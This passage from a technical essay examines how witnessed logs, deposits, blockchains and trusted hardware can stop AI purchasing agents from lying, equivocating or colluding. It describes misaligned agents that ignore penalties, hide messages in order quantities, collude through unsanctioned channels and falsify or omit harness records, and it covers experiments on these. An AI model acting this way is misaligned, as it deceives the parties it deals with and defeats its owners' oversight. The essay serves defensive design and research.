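Equivocation therefore does not pay if qS exceeds G. If G is 1,000 and q is 0.5, the deposit S must exceed 2,000. With a deposit of 2,500, D would lose 250 on average by equivocating.

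If a court or the group's rules also made D return the gain, D's expected profit would be (1 − q)G − qS, and a deposit just above 1,000 would be enough. If D can keep the gain and q is only 1 per cent, the deposit must be more than 100,000.

The probability q covers collecting the deposit as well as detecting the equivocation through gossip. A and B must still have D's signed statements, the deposit must still be locked when they compare them, and whoever controls the deposit must take it. If A and B have an 80 per cent chance of collecting after they catch D, a detection rate of 50 per cent gives a q of 0.4, and the deposit must exceed 2,500. In a group of three, detection is likely, because A will soon ask B why the pool failed. In a large market, D could use one deposit to back statements to ten separate groups and deceive all of them at once. Its gain would then be 10,000, and a deposit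 of 2,500 would be too small even if detection were certain.

The Zero-Loss Blockchain limits this problem by capping the value of the payments in each block. It can also work with a small deposit if readers wait longer, although punishment was supposed to avoid that wait. In one of Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli's examples, attackers can gain up to twice a block's value by splitting the chain three ways. They have a 90 per cent chance of success on each block, but a payment becomes final only after 28 more blocks, so they must succeed 29 times in a row to gain anything. The chance of that is about 4.7 per cent, which makes the expected gain about 9.4 per cent of a block's value. A deposit of a tenth of that value is just enough to outweigh the gain.

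A deposit that deters D may be too small to compensate A. If the contract costs A 5,000 and D gains 1,000, a deposit of 2,500 makes equivocation unprofitable but covers only half of A's loss.

### Do penalties work on AI agents?

The condition assumes that whoever decides to equivocate also bears the loss. If D is an AI agent, the deposit belongs to the company that owns it. A misaligned agent (one that pursues goals its owner did not intend) may give the owner's money little weight. If it values each unit of the deposit at a tenth of face value, the deposit in the first example must exceed 20,000 instead of 2,000, and if it does not value the money at all, no deposit is large enough.

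The deposit still gives the owner a reason to supervise the agent. Suppose D would equivocate in one pool out of 100, the deposit is 2,000 and q is 0.5. The owner expects to lose 0.01 × 0.5 × 2,000 = 10 per pool, so supervision that prevents this is worth up to 10 per pool. With a deposit of 20,000, it would be worth up to 100. This works only if supervision can detect the agent's intentions or block its messages in time, and if the owner does not share in the gain from equivocation. An owner who wants D to equivocate is the dishonest speaker in the original condition.

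Expulsion does not depend on what the agent values. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli's system allows for members that try to cause disagreement whenever they can, whether or not they profit. An agent that ignores penalties would behave much the same way, and the group could still remove it once it had signed two contradictory statements.

This requires identities to be scarce. Expelling D cancels its key but leaves the agent intact. If D's owner can register a new key for free, D can return the same day and deceive the group again. Because software is easy to copy, D could also join under several names at once and exceed the number of liars the group can tolerate. The purchasing agents could prevent this by admitting one agent per registered company and keeping the company out after its agent is expelled. They could also require a new deposit for each key, though a rich owner could still buy many.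 Neither rule helps if several companies' agents run the same model and share its tendency to lie.

Neither deposits nor expulsion can prevent the first offence. An agent that needs to deceive A only once, to obtain a payment it can move out of reach or trigger an irreversible action, may accept any penalty. A could reduce its exposure by relying on punishment only for small or reversible orders. It should base the size limit on the loss it can tolerate, because it cannot know what a misaligned agent hopes to gain.

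## How would a group of AI agents use such a channel?

A group of AI agents would publish only the few statements that others will rely on for irreversible actions, and ordinary software would check the proof before any agent acted. A witnessed log delays each statement by about two seconds, which is short compared with the time current agents spend on a task. Developers built or specified several logging systems for agents in 2026, but most would not stop D from telling A and B different things.

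### One purchase through a witnessed log

Before the first purchase, the three owners give their agents the same settings. These include the public keys of the buyers, the supplier and the log's operator, and a list of four independent witnesses, three of whom must cosign. The owners also adopt the first-entry rule and agree that the supplier will submit the entry that closes the pool. Pool 7 then runs as follows:

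1. D signs "pool 7: 100 units" and submits it to the operator.
2. The operator checks D's signature, appends the order to the shared log and signs a new checkpoint.
3. The witnesses check that this checkpoint extends the last one they signed. The operator publishes it once three of them have cosigned.
4. A and B submit their orders in the same way. At the agreed time the supplier submits the closing entry, and the operator collects cosignatures on a checkpoint that includes it.
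5. A downloads the entries, rebuilds the root, checks the cosignatures and adds up the first order from each buyer. B does the same, and both get 300.
6. A and B send each other the final checkpoint and its entries, then sign the bulk contract.

D should have a proof of its order about two seconds after submitting it, and the closing entry takes about another two seconds. The exchange in step 6 protects B from an operator that hides the closing entry, since B would otherwise keep waiting while A signed. B can check the cosignatures itself, so it doesn't have to trust A. If A's message gets lost as well, A may still end up alone in the contract. The supplier can prevent this by making the contract binding only when all the buyers have signed.

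The table shows what D can still try.

| Stage | What D can try | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | Sign both "100 units" and "0 units" | Neither order counts until it is in the log |
| Submitting | Submit both orders | A and B count the first |
| Submitting | Submit nothing | A and B count zero |
| Submitting | Read the other orders before choosing its own | Works, unless the buyers hide their orders until the pool closes |
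| Cosigning | Get the operator to keep a second history for B | At most one history gets three cosignatures, if no more than one witness is corrupt |
| Announcing | Tell B privately that it ordered nothing | B uses the log instead |
| Buying | Order 100 units and never pay | Works |

B has to use the log even when D's private message is persuasive. D might write that the log has failed and that B must decide at once, which could mislead a language model. The owners should therefore put the check in the program that signs contracts. When the model requests a signature, the program calculates the total from the cosigned entries and signs only if the total is at least 300.

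The program must also get its keys from the owner. If it used keys that came with the proof, D could invent a log and four witnesses and sign everything itself. The 1F916 Protocol Project's *The Agent Record* (2026), a draft specification for logs about AI agents, forbids software from reporting a proof as authentic if it was checked with keys that came with it. The mistake is easy to make. Two outside reviewers each found a case of it in the project's own verification software, and the project later found another. The project also found that the software accepted forged proofs for logs with more than 2³² entries, because one operation handled only 32-bit numbers.

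### The same purchase with gossip or a blockchain

Gossip alone omits step 3, so D and the operator can give A and B separate histories that both pass step 5. A must therefore compare checkpoints with B and D before it signs, and D can stop the purchase by not answering. A and B must also be online at the same time, whereas with cosignatures, each can check them whenever it starts up.

The buyers and the supplier can post their entries to a blockchain, and A and B sign once the closing entry is final. If the pool closes at 3:00, they can sign at about 3:16 on Ethereum and at 4:00 or later on Bitcoin. No single operator can refuse an order, but each entry costs a fee, and the public can read any order that the buyers don't hide. The purchasing agents would probably gain little from a blockchain if they could find four witnesses they trusted.

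### Which statements are worth the wait?

A statement is worth publishing if every member must get the same version and at least one will act on it irreversibly. D's order meets both conditions, as do most bids and votes.

Rivals can read the log, so a bidder needs to hide its bid until bidding closes. It can do this by first publishing only H(bid ‖ r), where H is a hash function and r is a long random number. After bidding closes, it publishes the bid and r, and everyone checks that they produce the same hash. If the hash didn't include r, a rival could hash every plausible price until one matched. The bidder has to wait for two log entries instead of one. It could also look at the other bids and then refuse to reveal its own, so the rules must penalize refusal, for example with the loss of a deposit. The same method can keep votes secret until the count.

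The log should also record delegations of authority, such as an owner's limit on what its agent can spend. Suppose D's owner allows it to spend 10,000 and later withdraws the permission. D could show the supplier the permission and hide the withdrawal, so the supplier needs a recent checkpoint and must check that the log up to that point contains no withdrawal. If the supplier accepts checkpoints up to ten minutes old, D can keep spending for up to ten minutes after its owner withdraws permission.

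The time of a revocation also matters. A thief who steals a key on Monday could use it on Wednesday, after the owner has revoked it, and backdate the signature to Sunday. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes comparing the time of the revocation with the time the log added the signed entry, which the signer cannot choose. A dishonest log operator might still misstate when the entry was added, but the times on the witnesses' cosignatures would limit the size of the error.

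Public keys need the most protection, because every other check depends on them. If A and B have different keys for D, they may not be reading statements from the same speaker. The Agent Record draft therefore requires the log to record every new, replaced or revoked key.

Working messages, such as questions, drafts and partial results, don't need to go through the channel, because agents have legitimate reasons to send different messages to different colleagues and can usually correct a mistake. If the group wants evidence in case of a later dispute, each agent can sign its messages and publish a single hash of the latest batch every few minutes. Agents can keep working without waiting for the hash to be published.

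### How the wait compares with an agent's pace

The best available figures on how long agents work come from programming. Anthropic measured turns in its coding agent Claude Code, where a turn is a stretch of work without stopping. The median turn was about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 over several months. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the longest 0.1 per cent of turns lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes in October 2025.

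In *AI Agent Autonomy*, jellyfishresearch found similar durations in a separate set of Claude Code data. The median session lasted one minute, and one session in a hundred lasted 27 minutes or more. Newer agents may work at a different pace, and buying parts differs from writing code, so the comparison below is rough.

| Channel | Approximate wait | Compared with a 45-second turn |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted counter | 16 microseconds, plus network time | Negligible |
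| Solana, finality | 0.15 seconds (target) | 0.3 per cent |
| Log with witnesses | 2 seconds | 4 per cent |
| Ethereum, finality | 16 minutes | 21 turns |
| Bitcoin, six confirmations | 60 minutes | 80 turns |

For an agent that published one order per turn, the two-second delay would be minor. If it sent 20 working messages through the log in the same turn and waited for each, it would add 40 seconds and nearly double the turn, which is a practical reason to publish few statements. Agents also don't have to sit idle during the wait. D can do other work while the operator collects cosignatures, and A can prepare the contract before it signs.

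An hour's wait on Bitcoin is longer than nearly all the turns Anthropic measured. An agent that used Bitcoin would have to save its task and return to it later, and its owner would have to make sure it still had a record of what it was waiting for. This might be acceptable for a monthly contract. For agents that negotiate several times a minute, even two seconds could be too long, and a chip would have a clear advantage.

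### Who should run the log and the witnesses?

If the witnesses are independent, even D's owner could run the log without being able to show A and B different versions of it. But the owner could still delay B's order until after the closing entry, or refuse it. The supplier is a better choice because it wants the orders, although it would see each one as it arrived. An outside firm with no stake in the purchase would be better still. The IETF's *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, a draft for recording agents' actions, has an independent "Evidence Custodian" run the log, while the company that operates the agent issues the records. SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) is an IETF effort to standardise logs of signed statements.

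The witnesses must belong to different organisations. Nucleus' *Split-Trust* describes one owner running several witnesses for its own agents, with different cloud providers and key stores. This helps the owner if an intruder takes over one of its cloud accounts. Nucleus states that the benefit comes from separating possible points of failure, not from involving other organisations. For A and B, three witnesses that D's owner controls count as one.

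Each of the four companies in the purchase could instead run a witness, with three cosignatures required. This would still work if one company were dishonest, but would fail if D's owner and the supplier colluded. Outside organisations are less likely to profit from the deception.

Witness operators also have to preserve their records. According to Nucleus, the witness software it supplies keeps its record only in memory, so after a restart it would accept an old checkpoint as the first it had seen. Nucleus tells users to add permanent storage. The Agent Record draft protects readers from the same fault by giving little weight to a witness's first signature on a log, since the witness had no earlier checkpoint to compare.

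The owners should also ask who holds the agents' signing keys. If one hosting company runs all three agents and stores their keys, it can sign an order in the name of any of them. The Agent Record draft requires the log's operator to state whether the agent, its platform, a hardware module or someone else holds each key. Disclosing this doesn't protect the key, but A and B would at least know whom they have to trust when they rely on D's signature.

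### What developers had built by 2026

INK, a protocol for messages between agents, addresses a problem much like D's lie. Tulpa's *Witness Service* explains that an INK agent keeps a numbered chain of events, and that a malicious agent could keep two chains and show each counterparty a different one. INK agents therefore submit their events to a central service. The service accepts D's event 43 only if it contains the hash of event 42, and it rejects a second event 43. D signs the event, and the service returns a signed receipt with the event's position and the root of the tree.

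The service works as a log operator, despite its name. Tulpa runs it, and the documentation describes no outside cosignatures, so Tulpa could show A and B different trees. The public checkpoint in the documentation is unsigned, so a reader who saved it couldn't prove where it came from. Two signed receipts with different roots for the same tree size would prove that Tulpa had shown different trees. Agents can optionally use several services for important business.

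D could also equivocate through INK without Tulpa's help. The service has no access to the contents of messages, and the sample event in the documentation doesn't contain a hash of the message. D could record one message to A and another to B in a single, correct chain, then write "100" in the first and "0" in the second. Exposing this would require each event to include a hash of the order. Tulpa says the service is running but doesn't say how many users it has.

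The Agent Record draft describes a system with outside witnesses. In the project's own deployment, the log operator (a "registry" in the draft) signs a checkpoint every five minutes, and witnesses fetch and countersign it on the same schedule. An order that just missed both could wait about ten minutes to be covered by a countersigned checkpoint. Agents can also log a hash of the notes they store between sessions. If A starts afresh for each purchase, it can use this hash to check that nobody has changed its notes, including the last checkpoint it saved.

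However, the draft lets software report a record as "witnessed" on the basis of one witness of the reader's choice. Since A and B might choose different witnesses, the purchasing agents would need to add a common list of witnesses and a quorum. The 1F916 Protocol Project reports that its registry serves more than 600 agents. By August 2026, nobody outside the project had built a working verifier from the draft alone. The draft is an independent submission, so the IETF has not endorsed it.

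Figuera's system, Sello, uses a different signer: the online service that an agent calls. The service signs a receipt of what it received and did, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a log with witnesses. The agent cannot forge the receipt because it doesn't have the service's signing key. The service gets the owner's encryption key from the signed token that authorises the agent.

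In ten runs of 1,000 receipts on a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28 milliseconds. An owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds. Each receipt is 467 bytes, whatever the size of the action, because it contains only hashes of the inputs and outputs. But Figuera used a simulated log on the same machine and did not measure how long a real log takes. He suggests that services reply to the agent at once and publish the receipt afterwards, in which case the receipt can expose a lie but can't prevent it.

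Sello would help D's owner more than A and B. Suppose A and B act as services and each sign a receipt for the announcement they got from D. D's owner can decrypt both receipts and see that the hashes differ, but A cannot read B's receipt. This could help an honest owner catch a misaligned agent, but it doesn't help if the owner planned the deception. The operator could also omit receipts from the owner's search results, and the ones it returned would still pass their checks. Figuera has published working software but puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

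Some designs keep the log on the owner's own computer. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents PunkGo, an open-source program that records an agent's actions in a local Merkle tree. Recording an action took a median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds, and the program handled about 400 actions a second. The agent cannot alter the log, but anyone with full control of the computer can rebuild it. D's owner has that control, so they could make one version for A and another for B. Zhang acknowledges that at least two readers must compare roots to detect this, and that PunkGo does not yet include gossip or publish its roots elsewhere. Zhang's tests show that PunkGo suits people who want to watch their own agents.

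TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) reintroduces trusted hardware. The security company OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), it produces a signed record of the software an agent ran, the policies that applied and the tools it used. Hardware attests to the record, and a SCITT ledger can hold a public trace of it. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in August that it would govern the specification.

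The chip's designers and the ledger's operator could undermine TRACE. IETF's *SCITT Architecture* (2022), an early draft since replaced, required each ledger to keep its own history consistent but assumed no consistency between ledgers, so A and B should read the same ledger. Even then, a record that D ran approved software stops D's lie only if that software refuses to sign two orders for one pool. TRACE's project page (2026) describes version 0.1 as a developer preview that may still change. Infosecurity Magazine reports nearly 135,000 downloads of TRACE's software library in ten weeks, which shows interest but not how many companies use it.

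| System | Who signs | Who could show A and B different histories | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INK | The agent, then the service | Tulpa, which runs the service | Running, according to Tulpa |
| Agent Record | The agent, the registry and the witnesses | The registry, if A and B rely on different witnesses or the witnesses collude | In use for 600 agents, according to the project |
| Sello | The service that the agent calls | The log operator with enough corrupt witnesses | Working software, no adoption |
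| PunkGo | The program on the owner's computer | Anyone with full control of that computer | Tested open-source software |
| TRACE | Attested hardware | The ledger's operator, or someone who breaks the chip | Developer preview |

As described, none of the five carries out the whole purchase in the six steps above. The purchasing agents would do better to combine an ordinary log with the existing witness protocol and write their own rules for orders.

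### Can language-model agents agree at all?

Even a perfect channel only gives agents the same information. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether language-model agents then reach the same decision. In each round, every agent proposed a whole number between 0 and 50, explained its choice to all the others and voted on whether to stop. To succeed, they had to stop within 50 rounds with all honest agents holding the same number, and at least one honest agent had to have started with that number. The agents had no reason to prefer one number to another.

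Only 41.6 per cent of the 600 runs without liars succeeded. The larger of two Qwen3 models succeeded in 67.4 per cent of its runs and the smaller in 15.8 per cent. Groups of four did better than groups of 16. A prompt that mentioned possible liars reduced the larger model's success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent, although there were none. Success fell further when Berdoz and colleagues added one to four liars to eight honest agents. Groups that failed mostly ran out of time and rarely stopped on a wrong or inconsistent result.

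The simulation required the liars to send everyone the same message, so the agents already had the guarantee that a witnessed log provides. Their failures came from how they used the messages. The purchasing agents avoid much of this difficulty because a program adds up their orders and applies a fixed rule, so they don't negotiate a common number.

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) offers some evidence that moving part of a decision into ordinary code helps. In its experiments, 15 honest agents running a small Llama model did a similar task alongside liars who pushed for high or low numbers. With six liars among 21 agents, which is within the classical limit of one third, the honest agents never reached agreement, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds, though each setting had only ten runs. Agreement rose to about 100 per cent when a filter discarded the highest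 and lowest proposals before the model saw them, removing as many from each end as there were liars.

The filter worked even when it was set for six liars and there were fewer. But these liars chose extreme numbers, which the filter removes, and Anand and Pappas note that a cleverer liar could stay within the honest range. The method would also be wrong for the purchase, because an unusually large order may be real.

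Other experiments used questions with known answers. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that groups of seven agents still reached consensus on school mathematics problems when up to six members were malicious. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows that weighting answers by agents' reported confidence can fail badly if a liar claims complete confidence. In one test with seven agents, including one such liar, average accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 69.0 to 14.3 per cent. When each agent judged the others' answers for itself, accuracy was 69.5 per cent. A and B can't use this defence against D, because they can't tell from the content of the messages whether "100 units" or "0 units" is D's real order.

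Lee and colleagues define a liar to include an agent that sends different information to different neighbours, but the attack in these results is false confidence. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025), the liars inserted advertisements, altered numbers and colluded on scores. There appears to be no published experiment in which language-model agents equivocate while a log, gossip, witnesses or a blockchain carries their statements. The proofs work the same way whichever model an agent runs, so the most useful test would be whether agents wait for a proof when another agent urges them to act without one.

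## Which deceptions survive a shared record?

A shared record keeps A and B from acting on different orders from D, but at least five other deceptions remain possible. D can leave actions out of its own records, tell everyone the same lie, or make deals outside the log. D's owner can run several agents that appear to belong to different companies. The log's operator can also keep an honest agent's order out of the log. A trusted chip would not have stopped the first four, but the operator's interference is a new problem that the log adds.

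### Actions that never reach the record

Suppose the three buyers agree not to buy the same parts elsewhere while a pool is open. At the end of the month, D's owner gives A and B a log of D's purchases. D signed every entry, each entry contains the hash of the previous one, and no entry breaks the agreement. A and B can check the log's integrity, meaning that nobody has altered its entries. They also need to know whether it is complete, meaning that it includes every purchase D made.

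Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that integrity checks cannot establish completeness. The proof uses two possible histories. In the first, D makes two purchases through the pool and logs both. In the second, D also makes a third purchase from another supplier and doesn't log it. The log, its signatures, its hashes and any checkpoint held by an outside party are identical in both histories, so an auditor who has only this material must give the same verdict in both. Either "D kept the rule" or "D broke the rule" would be wrong in one of them, so the auditor can only answer that the evidence does not settle the question.

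Stronger cryptography would not change this, and neither would more witnesses, because they sign for whatever entries the operator submits. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a blockchain-anchored logging system for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

Proving a violation is easier than ruling one out. One authenticated record of a side purchase is enough to show that D broke the rule, even if other records are missing. To show that D kept the rule, A and B need a record that D doesn't control and that would have captured any side purchase.

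Even a second record may not explain what happened. In a teaching example constructed by Zhao, a company's agent keeps a signed, hash-chained log of the emails with attachments it sends outside the company. The log passes every check and lists three emails, but the company's mail gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, someone may have removed the entry, or a person may have used the agent's account.

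### A test with 28 false records

Zhao cites an experiment by Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, on the records that agents' harnesses keep. A harness is the software that passes messages between a language model and its tools, and it usually writes the record of what happened. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding harness, then made aider falsify that record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

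They also kept a separate ledger outside the harness, which logged every message to and from the model, every process that started and every file that changed. Comparing the two exposed the 14 omissions (entries only in the ledger) and the 14 fabrications (entries only in the harness's record).

The hash chain was bound to pass because the harness computed the hashes from a record that was already false, so that half of the result illustrates Zhao's proof but does not measure how often hash chains fail. The ledger's perfect score came from the easiest of several tests, because the experimenters knew in advance what was false. In a harder test, they fixed the rules for comparing the two accounts before making 84 new runs with another company's model. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. In an earlier test, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations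 but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records until the experimenters added exceptions to the rules.

Records can also be incomplete when nobody intends to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, the harness rejects the reply and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It rejected replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs with one model, and nothing in the saved records showed that anything was missing.

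A and B could not simply rely on such a ledger for D, because D's owner would run it, and Dai and colleagues assume that whoever runs the ledger is honest. As a partial check, they retrieved the model provider's copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched the ledger exactly. A and B could ask for the same comparison if D's owner allowed it, but if the owner runs the model on its own computers, no outside provider would have copies to compare.

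### Ways to expose a gap

The seller in D's side purchase could keep a record of it. If sellers publish signed receipts, as in Figuera's system, D cannot remove or alter them. But D can buy from a seller that issues no receipts or is willing to hide the sale. Figuera acknowledges that an owner who finds no receipts cannot tell whether the agent did nothing or acted where nobody was recording. He suggests requiring regular "heartbeat" receipts from a chosen set of services, but has not worked out the details. Such receipts would show that D was still in contact with those services, but not that it had avoided all others.

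Zhao recommends sending important actions through a component the agent does not control. If D could pay only through one bank account, the bank's statement would list every payment D made. A and B would have to trust the bank and make sure D had no other way to pay.

An outside witness can also store the number of records. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes a small open-source package that writes each of an agent's actions into a hash-chained file. The operator could delete an embarrassing day's records and recompute the chain, so the witness periodically stores the record count and the latest hash. If the witness stored a count of 500 on Monday evening, the operator can't later present a file in which Monday ends at 480.

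The project's page, *halo record*, presents this as the way to prove completeness, but also says an operator might never write a record. The witness cannot count such a record, so Zhao's proof still applies. The operator can also delete an entry before the witness next stores the count. The witness therefore protects only the entries it has already counted, and A and B benefit only if someone other than D's owner runs it. Help Net Security reports that most users so far are engineers and security researchers trying out the package.

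A third approach is to number messages as they pass. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes recorders at five points that an agent must use to act: model calls, tool calls, messages to other agents, memory changes and delegation of work. Each recorder numbers what passes through it, so if someone later removes entry 42, the record visibly skips from 41 to 43.

The recorder has to assign the numbers, because if D numbered its own messages, it could leave one out and reuse its number for the next. The system proposed by Sardianos and colleagues also covers only the channels that have a recorder, and they list the others as a remaining assumption. The recorders keep their signing keys in trusted hardware, so a group that adopted the design would still depend on that hardware. The paper presents an architecture but does not report a test of it.

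A trusted chip on D's computer would not have solved the problem either. It numbers only the statements that D's software submits to it, and that software can buy parts elsewhere without using the chip.

### The same lie to everyone

D can log an order for 100 units with no intention of paying. A and B read the same order, the pool reaches 300, and both sign the bulk contract. The log has worked correctly, because it recorded what D said. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly notes that a hash anchored on a blockchain can show that a record existed and has not changed, but not that it is true or that anyone authorised it.

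A lie told consistently can enter even a record that an outside party keeps. Dai and colleagues tested this by changing the output of a failed software test to show a pass, before either the model or the harness's record received it. The ledger logged everything that the harness sent to the model, so it contained the false result too, and a language model that used the ledger to examine the run was misled. However, the ledger had separately logged the test program's exit code, which revealed the lie in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide and raised no false alarm in 14 runs without a lie.

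The lie was detectable because the ledger recorded both the event and the harness's report of it. A and B can check some of D's claims the same way. If D says that its owner approved an order for 100 units, the owner's authorisation server should have a matching approval that names the quantity. In Zhao's example, the agent's chat window recorded an email as confirmed, but a complete log of approvals contained none for it, which was enough to show that the company's claim was false.

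No record can show whether D will pay next week. The supplier can reduce the risk by taking payment with the order or asking for a deposit that D loses if it does not pay. A chip would not help, because it signs whatever D's software submits. With either a chip or a log, A and B at least have the same signed order to use against D.

### Talk outside the channel

Agents do find other ways to communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated through an unsanctioned message board. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, according to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*.

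If D privately contradicts its logged order, B can ignore the message and use the log. Secret cooperation is harder to deal with. Suppose B is also dishonest, and B and D want A to pay more for its parts than they pay for theirs. They agree in private to order zero units through the shared pool and buy through a separate one. A reads a correct log with one order for 100 units and two for zero. Neither B nor D has contradicted itself, and A cannot tell from the log that they planned this together.

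An owner can limit such contact by controlling its agent's network connection. In the 84 runs with the other company's model, Dai and colleagues let the harness connect to the outside only through a program that logged its traffic to the model, and no other outside connection succeeded. This could help an honest owner whose agent is misaligned. But A cannot impose it on D, and D's owner has no reason to use it if they want the secret deal.

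Agents can also hide messages in permitted ones. If B and D had agreed on a code beforehand, an order for 103 units instead of 100 could signal to B which supplier to use. The buyers could make this harder by allowing only orders in multiples of 50, but a choice between 50 and 100 still carries a little information. A trusted chip has the same limits, because it guarantees that D's numbered statements are consistent but doesn't control what D sends by other means or how B interprets a number.

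### One owner behind several agents

Suppose the buyers decide by majority vote which supplier to use. D's owner enters two more agents, E and F, under the names of companies it secretly controls. The log shows five buyers, each with its own key and a single consistent history, but D's owner has three of the five votes and can always outvote A and B.

The log identifies keys, not the people or companies behind them. Sardianos and colleagues report that no identity standard in practical use traces an agent's authority back to a human. The rule of one agent per registered company helps only if somebody checks who owns the companies.

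Several agents can also make it hard to assign blame. Sardianos and colleagues describe "attribution laundering", in which someone spreads a harmful act over interchangeable agents. Suppose D, E and F are each programmed to enter a false order if the other two do not. If D enters it, D's owner can argue that D made no difference, because E or F would have done the same.

Their proposed measure compares the effect of removing all the agents with the effects of removing them one at a time. Let v(S) be the probability that removing the set of agents S would have prevented the harm. For the full set N, the measure is

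ρ = (v(N) − Σ v({a})) / v(N),

where the sum runs over the individual agents a. In the example, removing any one agent prevents nothing, so each v({a}) is 0. Removing all of them prevents the harm, so v(N) is 1 and ρ is 1. If D had acted alone and no other agent would have replaced it, v({D}) would be 1 and ρ would be 0. A value near 1 therefore shows that the group caused the harm even though no single agent was decisive.

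To estimate these probabilities, investigators would have to rerun the recorded events many times with different agents removed. They would need the model versions, settings and tool responses, which D's owner might refuse to provide. A high value also does not show that the agents have the same owner, since independent companies can keep backup agents that would act the same way.

Chips do little to stop one owner from holding several identities. Levin and colleagues' design gives each component its own key, so an owner who buys three components gets three valid identities. The cost of the hardware might discourage someone from creating thousands of agents, but not two or three.

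### An order that the log refuses

Suppose B submits its order for 100 units at 2:55 and the pool closes at 3:00. The operator holds the order back until 3:01. Every reader counts 100 from A, 100 from D and nothing from B, so the pool fails. The witnesses have no reason to object, because every checkpoint correctly extends the one before. B knows what happened but cannot prove it, since its signature does not show when the operator received the order.

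With a chip, B would have sent its order and the chip's attestation straight to A and D. A slow network could still have delayed the message, but no log operator could have refused it. The operator's power to refuse entries is therefore a disadvantage of using a log instead of a chip.

B can make a refusal harder by submitting early and asking A and the supplier to submit the same signed order. The operator must then refuse several parties, who can confirm B's account even if they cannot prove it. B could also hide its order until the pool closes, as bidders can hide their bids, to stop the operator selecting orders by size, although the operator could still recognise B's signature.

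Figuera worries that a log could withhold entries from search results. It could return ten matching receipts when there are twenty, and all ten would pass their checks. He suggests sending entries to several independent logs and having readers check all of them. This also helps against a log that refuses an entry, since one dishonest log cannot suppress B's order unless all the others help.

However, using several logs gives D a new way to equivocate, because it can submit "100 units" to one log and "0 units" to another. The first-entry rule does not settle which order counts, since entries in different logs have no common sequence. The buyers could treat conflicting orders as void, but then A and B must read every log before acting. If one log is offline, they have to wait, because it may contain a conflicting order. Using several logs therefore makes it harder to exclude B, but it also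 lets any one operator stop the purchase by taking its log offline.

A blockchain avoids this choice because it keeps one list that no single operator controls. The pool only has to stay open long enough for an honest participant to add B's order.

### What the record reveals

A competitor could learn from the buyers' orders how much each company produces, when demand rises and which supplier it uses. An append-only log keeps this information permanently. Valsorda faced a similar problem because the first version of his encryption key directory published every user's email address.

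Hashing the addresses would not have hidden them, because outsiders could guess an address and check it against the hash, just as rivals could guess a bid hashed without a random number. Halo-record stores hashes instead of the original values, along with a summary stripped of recognisable secrets and personal data. Outsiders may be able to guess values with few possibilities, such as prices, from their hashes in the same way.

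Valsorda used a verifiable random function instead. This works like a hash that only the holder of a private key can compute, but that anyone can check with a public key and a short proof. Each input has exactly one correct output. The log contains the output for each email address, so someone without the private key cannot guess addresses and check them against the log.

The drawback is that monitors must ask the server for the output for an address before they can find its entries in the log. They still have to download the whole log to be sure they have found all of an address's entries. The server can give users some privacy after they leave by no longer answering requests for their addresses. Their entries must stay in the log, but new readers can't link those entries to them.

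The purchasing agents could adapt this method to hide their orders while still letting a witness block duplicates. D would label its entry with the function's output for "pool 7" under its own key, and encrypt the order so that only the other buyers and the supplier could read it. A second order from D for pool 7 would need the same label, so a witness could refuse it without learning the quantity or which pool it was for. A and B would check the label with D's public key, so D could not get a second order through by making up a different label.

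Encryption still leaves some information visible. The receipts in Figuera's system hide what an agent did, but they reveal which service signed them and contain a reference that links all the receipts for the same authorisation. An observer could count them and see when the agent was active. In the buyers' log, the number and timing of entries could show that a large purchase was under way. *Agent Flight Recorder* also encrypts its contents by default, but lets the owner disclose single events to an auditor. The auditor can check only the events the owner chooses to disclose.

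For three buyers, the simplest solution is probably to keep the entries private and give the witnesses only checkpoints and consistency proofs, which contain hashes. The buyers and the supplier can read all the entries, so they do not need a public monitor. They would have to keep their own copies of the entries. In a later dispute, an outside investigator could check those copies against the cosigned checkpoints but could not recover an entry that every party had lost.
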